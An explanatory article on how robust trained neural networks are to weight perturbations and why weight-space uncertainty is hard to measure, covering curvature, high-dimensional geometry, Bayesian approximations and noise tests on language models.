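# How robust a trained neural network is to small changes in its weights, and why that uncertainty is hard to measure

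## Weights, perturbations and uncertainty: the basic ideas

An artificial neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. A small image classifier may have thousands of weights, and the largest language models have hundreds of billions. Listed together, the weights form a vector θ with d entries, so a trained network is a single point in a d-dimensional space. Its output for an input x is f(x; θ). Training moves this point until the outputs fit a set of examples.

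Researchers have studied the region around a network's trained weights for two reasons. Some want to measure robustness, which is about how much the network's behaviour changes when its weights shift slightly. Others want to measure uncertainty, so they ask which other weights would have fitted the same examples and how far the outputs of networks with those weights would differ from the trained network's. The two problems share most of their mathematics, so it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to the other.

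The weights of deployed networks change for several reasons. Quantizing a model (storing each weight in, say, 4 bits instead of 16 to save memory) rounds every weight to a nearby value. *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) mentions random bit errors in chips that run at low voltage, and attackers who flip bits in memory. Analog chips, which multiply numbers using electric charge or light, use much less energy but add noise. Their imperfections differ from device to device and drift with temperature (Klein, 2025, *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*). Developers who have trained a model to refuse dangerous requests want to know whether the refusals survive such changes and further training.

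Uncertainty matters to people who act on predictions, in medicine for instance, because they need answers given with 90% confidence to be right about nine times in ten. Klein criticizes ordinary classifiers because their scores look like probabilities but often stay high on inputs unlike anything in the training data.

### What to measure when the weights move

Call the trained weights θ₀ and the shift, or perturbation, δ. Training reduces a number called the loss, here the average negative log-probability that the network gives to the right answers in n examples:

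L(θ) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)

The obvious thing to measure after a perturbation is the change in this number, ΔL = L(θ₀ + δ) − L(θ₀). Alternatively one can forget about right answers and compare the new outputs with the old ones. The usual yardstick for that is the KL divergence,

KL = average over inputs x of Σ_y p(y | x, θ₀) log [ p(y | x, θ₀) / p(y | x, θ₀ + δ) ],

which is zero if the two networks give identical probabilities and positive otherwise. Or one can count passes and failures, such as correct answers on an exam.

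These measures can give very different results for the same perturbation. Suppose a network answers two questions, each with two options, and gives the right option probability 0.6 both times. A perturbation raises the first probability to 0.75 and lowers the second to 0.48. The product of the two probabilities is 0.36 before and after, so the loss is unchanged. But the KL divergence averages about 0.04 nats (units based on natural logarithms) per question, and accuracy drops from two out of two to one out of two.

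Errors can also cancel in the exam score. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, compared quantized language models with their originals on seven benchmarks. Accuracy changed by at most 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The two kinds of flip nearly balance, even though a random change has more ways to spoil a right answer than to repair a wrong one, because wrong answers change more easily. They tend to have a smaller margin, which is the gap in probability between the two leading options. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model had an average margin of 0.758 where it was right and 0.434 where it was wrong. One 4-bit rounding scheme changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

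Two changes to a network that produce the same KL divergence can also affect its quality differently. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, deleted weights from a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model by two methods, matched at a KL divergence of 0.10 nats on school mathematics problems. Deleting the smallest weights lowered accuracy by 33.3 points. Wanda, which considers both the size of each weight and the signals it receives, raised accuracy by 4.8 points. A claim that a network is robust therefore needs to include the measure used.

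### Slopes and curvature

For small δ there is a standard approximation to the change in loss, the second-order Taylor expansion:

ΔL ≈ g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

The gradient g is a list of d slopes, each giving the rate at which the loss changes as one weight increases and the others stay fixed. At a minimum all the slopes are zero, so only the second term remains, though in practice training often stops a little short of a minimum. H is the Hessian, a d-by-d table of second derivatives that describes the loss's curvature, or how the slopes change as the weights move.

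Because H is symmetric, one can always find d perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, along which the curvature acts separately. If the perturbation goes a distance cᵢ along direction i, and λᵢ is the eigenvalue (the curvature) there, then at a minimum

ΔL ≈ ½ (λ₁c₁² + λ₂c₂² + … + λ_d c_d²).

A large eigenvalue means that the loss rises steeply along the corresponding eigenvector, and an eigenvalue near zero means that the loss is nearly flat in that direction. A negative eigenvalue means that the loss curves downwards, so the point is not a minimum. The average effect of random perturbations on the loss depends on the sum of the eigenvalues, while the effect of the worst perturbation of a given length depends on the largest one.

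Even in a model with two weights, the loss can be much more sensitive to changes in one direction than in another. Let f(x; θ) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ predict a number that has random noise of variance 1. The loss is then half the average squared error, plus a constant. Suppose x₁ is 2 in every training example, and x₂ is 0.02 in half of them and −0.02 in the other half. The Hessian is the average of the products of the inputs, which is 4 for θ₁, 0.0004 for θ₂, and zero for the cross terms. Starting from the minimum, moving θ₁ by 1 raises the loss by 2, while moving θ₂ by 1 raises it by 0.0002. If an extra loss of up to 0.02 is acceptable, θ₁ alone can move by only 0.1, but θ₂ alone can move by 10, so the region of acceptable weights is an ellipse 100 times as long as it is wide.

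The expansion is exact here because the loss is quadratic. In a real network it holds only near θ₀, and one has to measure how near.

### The Fisher matrix

The KL divergence has a simpler expansion than the loss. It is zero at δ = 0 and can never be negative, so it has no slope there, and the first term that survives is the quadratic one, as in the short derivation in *Brain-like Variational Inference* (2024):

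KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ

The matrix F is the Fisher information matrix. It is the average of ggᵀ over many draws, where g is the gradient of log p(y | x, θ) with respect to θ, for an input x and an answer y drawn from the network's own probabilities. Equivalently, F is the Hessian of the KL divergence at δ = 0, which is the useful definition here.

F and H both average the second derivatives of −log p(y | x, θ), but H uses the answers y in the data, while F uses answers drawn from the model (*New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, 2014). F therefore needs no labels, and its eigenvalues are never negative.

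Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, split H into a sum of two matrices, which shows when it equals F. The first, the generalized Gauss-Newton matrix, combines the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs with the first derivatives of f with respect to the weights. For the usual regression and classification losses, this matrix equals F. The second multiplies the second derivatives of f by the residuals, which are the remaining errors on the training data. If a network fits its data perfectly, the residuals are zero and H = F. In the two-weight model, f has no second derivatives in θ, so H = F whatever the errors. A language model never predicts text perfectly, so its H and F differ.

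Kunstner and colleagues also warn about the empirical Fisher, which uses the training labels in the gradient formula for F. Many papers use it as a stand-in for curvature, sometimes calling it just the "Fisher", but in general it does not capture curvature.

Because of the quadratic form, halving the perturbation δ cuts the KL divergence to a quarter. It only halves the shifts in margins (the gaps between class scores), which are proportional to δ. The number of changed decisions should therefore grow roughly as the square root of the KL divergence. In the simplest case, Tsai and colleagues show that if no weight in the last layer moves by more than ε, the margin between two classes changes by at most 2ε times the sum of the absolute values of that layer's inputs.

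Felicio tested this on 802 copies of 19 open language models, some compressed and some with random noise added to the weights. For each model on each collection of text, the exponent was close to one half, though often measurably different from it. The relation held up to a KL divergence of about 0.25 nats, which covers most models rounded to 4 bits. At 2 bits nearly every decision flipped, and an expansion around θ₀ is no use there. The constant in front of the square root also varied fourfold between pairs of model and text, so a KL divergence of 0.1 nats doesn't correspond to a fixed rate of changed decisions. Total variation, which is half the summed absolute difference between the two sets of probabilities, was a much better guide to that rate, which was typically 1.05 times the total variation.

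### From one set of weights to a distribution

None of this involves the question of which weights the data support. Bayesian statistics answers it with a probability distribution over θ. One starts from a prior p(θ), chosen before seeing the data D, very often a bell curve centred on zero. Bayes' rule turns it into the posterior:

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D)

In logarithms, this becomes −log p(θ | D) = nL(θ) − log p(θ) + constant. The first term on the right is the training loss multiplied by the number of examples. Many training recipes add a penalty on large weights, and the doctoral thesis *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) identifies that penalty with the term −log p(θ). On this reading, ordinary training searches for the peak of the posterior and discards the rest.

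A Bayesian prediction keeps the rest. It averages the predictions of all possible networks, each with its posterior probability as its share:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

The prediction is less certain when the plausible networks disagree about x. More data could reduce this part of the uncertainty, called epistemic, but not the random noise in the answers themselves. Computing the posterior exactly requires p(D), an integral over all d dimensions, which Sommer and Rügamer (2026) name as the key obstacle for large networks in *Position: The Time for Sampling Is Now!*. Practical methods approximate the posterior or draw samples from it.

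A network can be trained to output its own error bar, but that error bar can be unreliable far from the training data. In the thesis, a network that turned points in a plane into small images of handwritten digits also learned to predict the variance of each pixel. The predicted variances were sensible near the training data, but the smallest was far from any training point, because the variance prediction there was itself an extrapolation. Uncertainty calculated from a distribution over weights behaved better.

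### Why flat directions matter twice

In the two-weight model, with 100 training examples and a prior variance of 1 on each weight, the posterior variance along direction i is 1/(nλᵢ + 1), so the standard deviation is 0.05 for θ₁ and 0.98 for θ₂. The data greatly reduce the uncertainty in θ₁ but leave θ₂ almost as uncertain as it was under the prior. For a new input that resembles the training examples, x = (2, 0.02), the epistemic standard deviation of the prediction is about 0.1. For x = (2, 5), it is 4.9, because shifting θ₂ by 1 barely changes the training loss but changes the prediction for this input by 5.

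The small eigenvalue therefore means that the model is very robust to changes in θ₂ on the training data, but also that uncertainty about θ₂ makes its predictions very uncertain for inputs with a large x₂.

Miani, Roy and Hauberg (2024), in *Bayes without Underfitting*, illustrate this by fitting a quadratic curve, which has three coefficients, to two observations. If the observations are at x = 0 and x = 1, adding any multiple of x² − x to the curve leaves it unchanged at both points but moves it by six times that multiple at x = 3. They prove a general version for linearized networks, in which a linear approximation around θ₀ replaces f. If the weights vary only in directions that leave every training output fixed, the predictions have zero variance on the training inputs. On a new input they have positive variance, provided that the gradients of the outputs there are not all linear combinations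 of the gradients at the training inputs. Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019), in *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*, call such a prediction underdetermined and use the effect to flag inputs where the prediction is doubtful.

Moving the weights along some flat directions doesn't change the network's output on any input. For example, many networks use ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero. Doubling all the weights leading into such a unit and halving those leading out leaves the network's output the same on every input. Counting near-zero eigenvalues therefore overstates how much the data leave uncertain about the network's outputs.

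More data also affects robustness and uncertainty differently. If the two-weight model is trained on 10,000 similar examples instead of 100, the Hessian of the average loss doesn't change, so a chip with a given amount of noise raises that loss by the same amount as before. But the posterior standard deviation falls from 0.05 to 0.005 for θ₁, and from 0.98 to 0.45 for θ₂.

The choice of prior matters only for uncertainty. It has a large effect in flat directions, where the data barely constrain the weights and the error bar comes mostly from the prior. With 100 examples, widening the prior's standard deviation from 1 to 10 raises the uncertainty at x = (2, 5) from 4.9 to about 22, even though the data and the curvature stay the same. An engineer who studies robustness can take the size of δ from the hardware or the rounding scheme, but there is no such external source for uncertainty.

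## How random directions and volumes behave in high dimensions

One can draw the region of acceptable weights for a model with two weights and see where a random step would land, but this is impossible with a million weights, and intuitions from two or three dimensions are often badly wrong there. Most methods for studying the region around a trained network's weights depend on a few facts about random noise, curvature and volume in high dimensions, which have short derivations.

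### The length and direction of random noise

Suppose every weight receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The squared length of the perturbation is

|δ|² = δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d².

The squared length of the noise is a sum of d squared weight changes, each with mean σ² and variance 2σ⁴, so it has mean dσ² and standard deviation σ²√(2d). The ratio of the standard deviation to the mean is √(2/d), which shrinks as d grows, so for large d the length of the noise is almost always close to σ√d. With d = 10⁶ and σ = 0.01, hardly any weight moves by more than 0.05, but the network as a whole moves a distance of about 10, and in about 99.5% of draws the distance is between 9.98 and 10.02.

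The density of this noise depends only on its length, so it favours no direction. Along any d perpendicular axes, including the eigenvectors of the Hessian, each axis gets on average 1/d of the squared length. Any k axes chosen in advance together get about k/d, so in a million dimensions, ten such axes get about one part in 100,000.

Two random directions in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between them averages zero and has a typical size of 1/√d, where d is the number of weights. For a million weights, the typical cosine is 0.001, which puts the angle about 0.06 degrees away from a right angle. By Pythagoras' theorem, two noisy copies of a network are about √2 times as far from each other as each is from the original. A random direction is nearly perpendicular to the gradient for the same reason, so the slope along it is typically 1/√d of the steepest slope.

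### Average and worst-case rises in loss

Near a minimum, the rise in loss is ½(λ₁c₁² + … + λ_d c_d²), where cᵢ is the distance moved along eigenvector i. Under Gaussian noise each cᵢ² averages σ², so

average ΔL ≈ ½σ² (λ₁ + … + λ_d) = ½σ² tr(H).

The trace, tr(H), is the sum of the eigenvalues. If the step has a fixed length ρ and a random direction, each cᵢ² averages ρ²/d, so the average rise is ½ρ² tr(H)/d, which is ½ρ² times the average eigenvalue.

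For the worst step of length ρ, the squares cᵢ² must add up to ρ², and the rise is largest when all of that goes to the largest eigenvalue:

worst ΔL ≈ ½ρ² λmax.

The ratio of the worst rise to the average rise is therefore λmax divided by the average eigenvalue. If no eigenvalue is negative, this ratio lies between 1, when the curvature is the same in every direction, and d, when all the curvature is in one direction.

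Take a network with a million weights whose Hessian has ten eigenvalues of 100 and 999,990 eigenvalues of 0.001. The ten large ones add up to 1,000 and the small ones to almost exactly 1,000, so the trace is about 2,000 and the average eigenvalue is 0.002. For a step of length 0.1:

- A random step raises the loss by about ½ × 0.01 × 0.002 = 0.00001.
- The worst step raises it by ½ × 0.01 × 100 = 0.5, which is 50,000 times as much.

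Repeating the random test hardly helps find the worst step. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) gives the variance of the curvature along a random direction as 2/(d + 2) times the variance of the eigenvalues. In this example, the rise therefore varies by about 22% from one random step to the next. The largest rise in a thousand random steps would be about 0.00002, or twice the average. The chance that a single step raises the loss by at least ten times the average is around 10⁻³⁵.

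Raghavan, Li and Thomson (2020), in *Geometric algorithms for predicting resilience and recovering damage in neural networks*, found this gap between random and chosen directions in real image classifiers. They used a matrix that gives the squared change in the network's outputs instead of the Hessian of the loss, but the sum over eigenvalues has the same form. A VGG-11 network classified 91% of test images correctly on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. After random steps of length 1, it scored between 88% and 91%. A step of the same length along directions with large eigenvalues reduced its accuracy to 13%, barely above chance, and the network labelled most of the images as cars. In a smaller network for handwritten digits, none of a thousand random directions lowered accuracy from 98% to below 97.2%, while a chosen direction lowered it to 70%.

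The source of the perturbation determines which of the two numbers matters. Random noise in a chip is unlikely to line up with the steep directions, but an attacker who flips bits can look for them. A random step is also a poor model of further training, which follows gradients.

If training stopped before reaching a minimum, the slope also matters. Gaussian noise is as likely to go up the slope as down, so the slope adds nothing to the average change in loss. In a single random step of length ρ, the slope typically raises or lowers the loss by ρ|g|/√d, compared with a rise of ρ|g| for a step straight up the gradient. If the gradient in the example has length 0.01, the slope and the curvature typically change the loss by equal amounts in a random step of length ρ = 0.01. Much shorter random steps lower the loss almost half the time, and much longer ones almost always raise it.

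### How volume depends on radius

If every radius of a region in d dimensions shrinks by the same factor, its volume shrinks by that factor to the power d. With a million weights, shrinking every radius by 1% multiplies the volume by 0.99 to the power 1,000,000, or about 10⁻⁴³⁶⁵. Half the volume of a million-dimensional ball is in the outermost 0.00007% of its radius.

Betancourt (2017), in *A Conceptual Introduction to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, gives another way to picture this. If we divide each side of a box centred on the trained weights into three equal parts, the central cell has 1/3 of the volume in one dimension, 1/9 in two and 1/27 in three. For a million weights, its share is about one part in 10⁴⁷⁷¹²¹.

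Regions of low loss are very small for the same reason. In a quadratic bowl with positive curvature in every direction, the loss rises by ε at a radius of √(2ε/λᵢ) along eigenvector i. Halving ε divides every radius by √2 and therefore the volume by 2 to the power d/2. Liao and Poggio (2017), in *Theory of Deep Learning II*, use this shrinkage to explain why adding significant noise to a network almost never lowers its loss: the region with lower loss is too small for a random step to hit. In a bowl with as many dimensions as their network had weights (188,810), halving ε would divide the volume by about 10²⁸⁴¹⁹.

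They offer this only as a simple first model and doubt that it fully describes the real loss surface. A real network also has directions in which the loss barely changes, and the radii along them need not shrink in proportion to √ε, so the volume can fall much more slowly than the quadratic formula predicts.

### The typical set

In one dimension, most draws from a bell curve land near its peak. In d dimensions the density is still highest at the centre, but there is very little volume there. The probability of a draw at distance r is the density at that distance multiplied by the volume of a thin shell with radius r:

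p(r) ∝ r^(d−1) × exp(−r²/2σ²).

The first factor grows with r and the second falls. Setting the derivative of the product's logarithm to zero gives (d − 1)/r = r/σ², so the product is largest at r = σ√(d−1), which matches the length found earlier. The spread of r around this value is about 0.7σ, however large d is. With a million weights, the density at the centre is about 10²¹⁷⁰⁰⁰ times the density in the shell. Even so, the chance that a draw lands within half the usual distance from the centre is below 10⁻¹³⁸⁰⁰⁰.

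The typical set is the region where density and volume are both large enough to matter. Betancourt explains that averages over a high-dimensional distribution come almost entirely from this set. *A Conceptual Introduction to Markov Chain Monte Carlo Methods* (2019) points out that most samples therefore lie away from the distribution's peak. The typical set also stays the same when the weights are described in different coordinates, such as the logarithm of a weight instead of the weight itself, whereas the point of highest density can move.

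A trained network can thus be a very unusual member of a distribution centred on it, just as a person who is exactly average in a thousand ways would be very unusual. Where the data dominate the prior, the posterior variance along direction i is about 1/(nλᵢ), where n is the number of training examples and λᵢ is the curvature. The expected rise in loss from that direction is ½λᵢ/(nλᵢ) = 1/(2n), whatever the curvature. With 50,000 training examples and 100,000 such directions, a typical draw from the posterior has a loss 1 nat higher than the trained network, if the quadratic approximation holds that far out. For comparison, guessing evenly among ten classes gives a loss of 2.3 nats.

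Evaluating an output at the centre is still enough for some questions. For example, if the output depends linearly on the weights, its average over the Gaussian equals its value at the centre. The more the output curves within the typical set, the more its average can differ from its value at the centre.

### What the shell does to Bayesian networks

In *Radial Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019), Farquhar, Osborne and Gal argued that this geometry causes a practical failure. They studied mean-field variational inference, which approximates the posterior by giving each weight an independent Gaussian with mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ. Training adjusts both, balancing the fit to the data against a penalty for departing from the prior. With a standard Gaussian prior, the part of the penalty that involves σᵢ is ½σᵢ² − log σᵢ, which is smallest at σᵢ = 1.

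The training procedure has to estimate the fit from a few random draws of the weights. In a layer with D weights, the draws are about σ√D from the mean and √2 times as far from each other, so their gradients can differ greatly. Farquhar and colleagues measured this in a convolutional layer with 512 channels and 3-by-3 filters. If the layer has equal numbers of input and output channels, it has about 2.4 million weights, and noise with σ = 0.3 has a length of about 460. When σ rose above roughly 0.3, the variance of the gradient estimates exploded. The penalty has an exact gradient, so the optimizer kept reducing it at the expense of the fit. In one run, accuracy on the training data began to fall after about 150 passes through the data.

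Their remedy keeps the random direction but draws the length separately:

δ = σ × (ε/|ε|) × r,

where ε is standard Gaussian noise and r is a single draw from a standard bell curve. (With different σᵢ, each weight's noise uses its own.) The perturbation now has an average length of about 0.8σ in any number of dimensions, and there is no shell far from the mean.

The test of radial noise used photographs of retinas and networks with about 15 million weights, trained to detect eye disease. Plain mean-field inference, which uses Gaussian noise, had an AUC of 63.6%, and the radial version had 94.3%. AUC is the chance that a network ranks a random diseased eye above a random healthy one, so guessing gives 50%. The radial version was also easier to tune. Among 86 randomly chosen training settings for a smaller network, 44% gave good results with radial noise and 11% with Gaussian noise.

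However, the comparison changes the amount of noise as well as its distribution. For the same σ, radial noise moves each weight about √D times less than Gaussian noise does. Mean-field inference also scored 93.9% once Farquhar and colleagues applied common tricks, such as training the means first, starting with tiny variances and stopping early. They note that these tricks mainly keep the variances small, which fits their explanation but also suggests that most of the gain comes from less noise. They also found that discarding Gaussian draws far from the mean improved training, even though it biased the estimate of the loss. This improvement is what one would expect if distant draws were the problem.

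Later results were less favourable to the radial method. In *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (2022), it did clearly worse than the Gaussian method, mean-field inference, at detecting the same disease. On one measure of how well the methods rank cases when the least certain ones go to an expert, it scored 72.3, against 86.0 for mean-field inference and 88.9 for an ensemble of ordinary networks. Farquhar's doctoral thesis, *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022), discusses another unfavourable comparison, on residual networks, which have shortcut connections around their layers. He suggests that the shortcuts may weaken the effect, that the competing methods had been tuned much more, and that wanting his own method to win may have subtly influenced his experiments.

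Poor mean-field results also have an explanation that does not involve noisy gradients. In *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022) proved that the predictions of the best possible mean-field solution approach those of the prior as a fully connected network grows wider. The theorem requires Gaussian errors and an odd activation function, meaning that flipping the sign of its input flips the sign of its output. It does not cover the many networks that use ReLU, which is not odd.

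Gaussian noise on the weights can still work in large networks despite these two problems. In *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 and residual networks from scratch with a variational method that matched or outperformed Adam, a standard optimizer, using nearly the same amount of computation. How much the noise raises the loss depends on its direction as well as its length, σ√d. In the million-weight example, noise with σ = 0.003 has a length of 3, which is thirty times as long as the worst step considered earlier, but it raises the loss by only about 0.009 on average because nearly all of it lies in flat directions.

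### What random sampling can and cannot estimate

Averages of bounded quantities are easy to estimate by random sampling in any number of dimensions. Suppose one wants a network's average accuracy on a fixed test under a given kind of noise. Accuracy lies between 0 and 1, so by Hoeffding's inequality the mean of m independent draws misses the true average by more than t with probability at most 2 exp(−2mt²). About 740 draws are enough to come within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, however many weights the network has. A grid would be impractical. Betancourt notes that N values for each of d weights require N^d points, few if any of which would land in the typical set.

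The loss has no upper limit, so the same guarantee does not apply to it. The estimate is still good if the loss varies little between draws, as it does in the quadratic example, but it can be badly wrong if rare draws have enormous losses.

Random sampling can also bound how often random perturbations make a network fail. If a thousand noisy copies of a network all pass a test, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such copies would fail it. But this result gives almost no information about the worst perturbation of the same length, which may lie in a direction that random sampling has practically no chance of hitting. Finding that perturbation takes a directed search, such as one that follows gradients.

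Volumes are also hard to estimate from random directions, because a few directions can dominate the average. The volume of a region around the trained weights is exactly a constant times the average of r(u)^d over random directions u, where r(u) is the distance from the trained weights to the boundary in direction u and d is the number of weights. When d is a million, a radius 1% shorter than another contributes 10⁴³⁶⁵ times less, so the largest radius in the sample determines nearly the whole estimate. Scherlis and Belrose show that in a quadratic bowl, the squared radius along a typical random direction is close to the harmonic mean of the squared radii along the eigenvectors, while the true volume depends on their geometric mean, which is larger. In the million-weight example, ten steep directions are enough to make the typical estimate too small by about 150,000 orders of magnitude.

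## Testing a network by adding noise to its weights

The most direct way to learn how a network responds to changes in its weights is to change them and run it. The test needs no derivatives, and researchers have applied it to language models with 32 billion weights.

### The steps of a noise test

1. Choose a measure, such as the loss on a fixed text or the share of exam questions answered correctly, and record it for the unchanged network.
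2. Choose a noise distribution and a size σ.
3. Draw a perturbation δ, add it to the trained weights, and evaluate the new network on the same inputs.
4. Restore the original weights and repeat with fresh draws.
5. Repeat the whole procedure for other values of σ, and plot the average result and its spread against σ.

A common shortcut is to draw a single Gaussian direction δ with unit variance per weight and evaluate the network at θ₀ + αδ for a range of α. Because the length of Gaussian noise hardly varies in high dimensions, α can stand in for σ. With language models, it helps to use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token (a word or part of a word), so that any change in the text comes from the weights.

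### Why the scaling of the noise matters

The simplest noise has the same σ for every weight. But layers differ in the typical size of their weights, so noise with σ = 0.01 may be negligible in one layer but larger than the typical weight in another. One alternative multiplies σ by the typical weight size in each layer, or in each filter (the group of weights that produces one output channel). Another is multiplicative noise, which changes each weight in proportion to its size, so zero weights stay at zero.

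In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) added multiplicative noise to a 13-billion-parameter model that names pictures, in one of 40 layers at a time. They multiplied each selected weight by 1 + ε, where ε had a standard deviation between 1.1 and 2. Although this noise is typically as large as the weights themselves, the mildest settings lowered the share of correct names by only 5 to 10 percentage points. The most severe settings left 10% to 25% of names correct.

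The scaling can reverse a ranking even among networks that compute the same function. The three tiny networks in the table all return x when x is positive. Two have the form v·max(0, ux), with one ReLU unit, and the third is (a − b)x. The table gives the approximate standard deviation of each network's output at x = 1.

| Network | Noise of 0.1 on each weight | Noise of 10% of each weight |
|---|---|---|
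| u = 1, v = 1 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| u = 10, v = 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.14 |
| a = 11, b = 10 | 0.14 | 1.5 |

The second network looks about seven times as fragile as the third with equal noise, but the third looks about ten times as fragile as the second with multiplicative noise. Both rankings are valid because they measure robustness to different kinds of damage, so the noise should resemble the damage of interest. For example, many rounding schemes use a separate step size for each block of weights, so noise scaled per block resembles their rounding error better than noise with a single σ.

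The ranking of networks can also change with the size of the noise, which a test at a single size would not show. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, trained six versions of a GPT-2 model with 127 million weights. Without noise, the version trained with AdamW, a standard optimizer, had the lowest loss, at 3.05. A version trained with Gaussian noise on its weights had a loss of 3.11, the second highest of the six. At a noise size of α = 0.035, the order had almost reversed. The noise-trained version had the lowest loss, at 3.52, and the AdamW version had the highest, at 7.41.

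### Flat basins and steep cliffs

In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues tested the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-8B. They scored each model on general knowledge, school mathematics, programming, and safety, which they measured by whether the model refused harmful requests. Their plots show a basin for each ability, meaning that the score stays nearly constant up to some noise size and then collapses. They plotted one random direction per curve because different directions gave nearly identical results.

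For Qwen2.5-7B, the general-knowledge score stayed at 0.76 and the mathematics score at 0.84 up to α = 0.0015. The programming score declined more gradually than the word "basin" suggests. It started at 0.88, was 0.89 at α = 0.001, and fell to 0.80 at 0.003, 0.45 at 0.005 and zero at 0.006.

The width of the basin depends on the model, its size and the ability being tested. In Llama and Qwen, the safety basin was as wide as the one for general knowledge, but in Mistral it was much narrower. The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 had no clear flat region, while the 32-billion version had a basin nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion one. Since the length of the noise is α√d, the weights of the 32-billion model could move about four times as far as those of the 7-billion one.

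The same models fail almost immediately when their weights move in directions chosen to harm them. Chen and colleagues used gradients to search for such directions, fixing the length to match the random noise. Every score had already reached its worst value at the smallest step they plotted, so the plots show a sharp drop but not how small a step causes it. Raghavan and colleagues had found the same difference between random and chosen directions in small image classifiers, whereas these models have billions of weights.

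Fine-tuning, which means further training on new data, moves the weights in directions between these extremes. Chen and colleagues took three fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and measured the scores along the line from the original weights to each:

- Towards Qwen's own long-context version, trained on data similar to the original, safety behaved much as it did under random noise.
- Towards a version trained on Alpaca, a general set of instructions, the basin was narrower and its sides steeper.
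- Towards a version trained for ten steps on harmful examples, safety collapsed quickly, while the other abilities survived.

They argue that random noise gives an upper limit on the damage from benign fine-tuning, since training that aims to improve a model should harm it less. Their GPT-2 results only partly support this. The noise-trained version resisted fine-tuning better than the AdamW version. A third version, trained with mild continuous dropout, which multiplies the network's internal signals by noise, also withstood weight noise better than the AdamW version, with a loss of 4.97 against 7.41 at α = 0.035. But after the longest fine-tuning runs on each of four datasets, its loss on the original kind of text was higher than the AdamW version's, for instance 10.42 against 8.53 after training on web text.

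The distances also count against the argument. If the units Chen and colleagues give are right, those fine-tuning runs moved the weights only a hundredth as far as the random noise did, so they did much more damage per unit of distance.

### Why the score stays flat while the likelihood changes

The basins appear when the model has to produce an answer that either passes or fails. When Chen and colleagues measured the likelihood of text instead, performance changed smoothly as the noise increased. They say this is why Peng and colleagues (2024), who used likelihood, found a gradual decline.

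A simple model shows how the same network can have a gradual rise in loss and a seemingly sudden rise in flipped answers. Suppose the leading answer is ahead of its rival by 2 units of score, and noise shifts this lead by a random amount with standard deviation s, which is proportional to σ. The answer flips when the noise reduces the lead by more than 2. This happens in 0.003% of draws for s = 0.5, 2.3% for s = 1 and 16% for s = 2. The average rise in loss, which is proportional to σ² near a minimum, quadruples each time s doubles. The flip rate looks flat and then climbs steeply, although nothing inside the network changes abruptly.

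Chen and colleagues think the basins involve more than this threshold. They asked Qwen2.5-7B for help hacking a government database and compared the original model's answer with those of nine noisy copies, using greedy decoding. The wording varied, so the noise had flipped individual tokens, but every copy refused. They call this semantic stability. It may just be a second threshold, because many different texts count as a refusal and the wording can change a great deal before the answer stops being one. One prompt is also weak evidence for a general property of the basin.

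### What a count of safe directions proves

Chen and colleagues use a statistical test to address whether a few random directions can represent a space with 7 billion dimensions. For Qwen2.5-7B on the safety benchmark AdvBench, they state with 99% confidence that noise with σ = 0.01 leaves the score at its best value in over 90% of directions.

Such a claim takes few draws. If at most 90% of directions were safe, the chance that n independent draws would all be safe would be at most 0.9ⁿ, which is 0.0097 for n = 44. So 44 safe draws out of 44 are enough to claim with 99% confidence that more than 90% of directions are safe. Chen and colleagues' formula needs 51 because it also guards against error in the other direction. They drew 100,000 samples, which gives a tighter estimate and allows for some failures.

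This calculation doesn't depend on the number of weights, so the test works in any dimension. But like any random test, it will almost always miss rare directions. In 7 billion dimensions, fewer than one in 10¹⁵²⁰⁰⁰ directions have a cosine of at least 0.01 with a given harmful direction, so even 100,000 draws have practically no chance of finding the harmful directions that the gradient search found.

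The noise sizes in the paper are also hard to reconcile. In the test, over 90% of directions are in the safe region at σ = 0.01 and over 65% at σ = 0.02. But in the raw scores for the same model, safety is constant only up to 0.001, and the paper describes sampling α only up to 0.003 for the test. The logic of the test is sound, but the figure of 0.01 warrants caution.

### Noise that improves a model

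Some random perturbations make a model better at a task. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, define the solution density as the probability that noise raises a score s by at least a margin m:

density(m) = P[ s(θ₀ + δ) ≥ s(θ₀) + m ],

where every weight receives Gaussian noise with σ = 0.005. They measured it on Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and it rose steadily with size for every margin they tried. They describe large pretrained models as surrounded by a thicket of task experts. The experts are specialists: a perturbation that helps with one task often hurts others, and the rankings of perturbations on different tasks became less correlated as the models grew.

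Diverse training seems to matter for this effect. Gan and Isola reproduced it in a small network that continues one-dimensional curves. After training on many types of curve, the network's noisy copies continued a straight line in many different ways, some of them better than the original. After training on straight lines alone, the network was nearly perfect at them, which left little for noise to improve.

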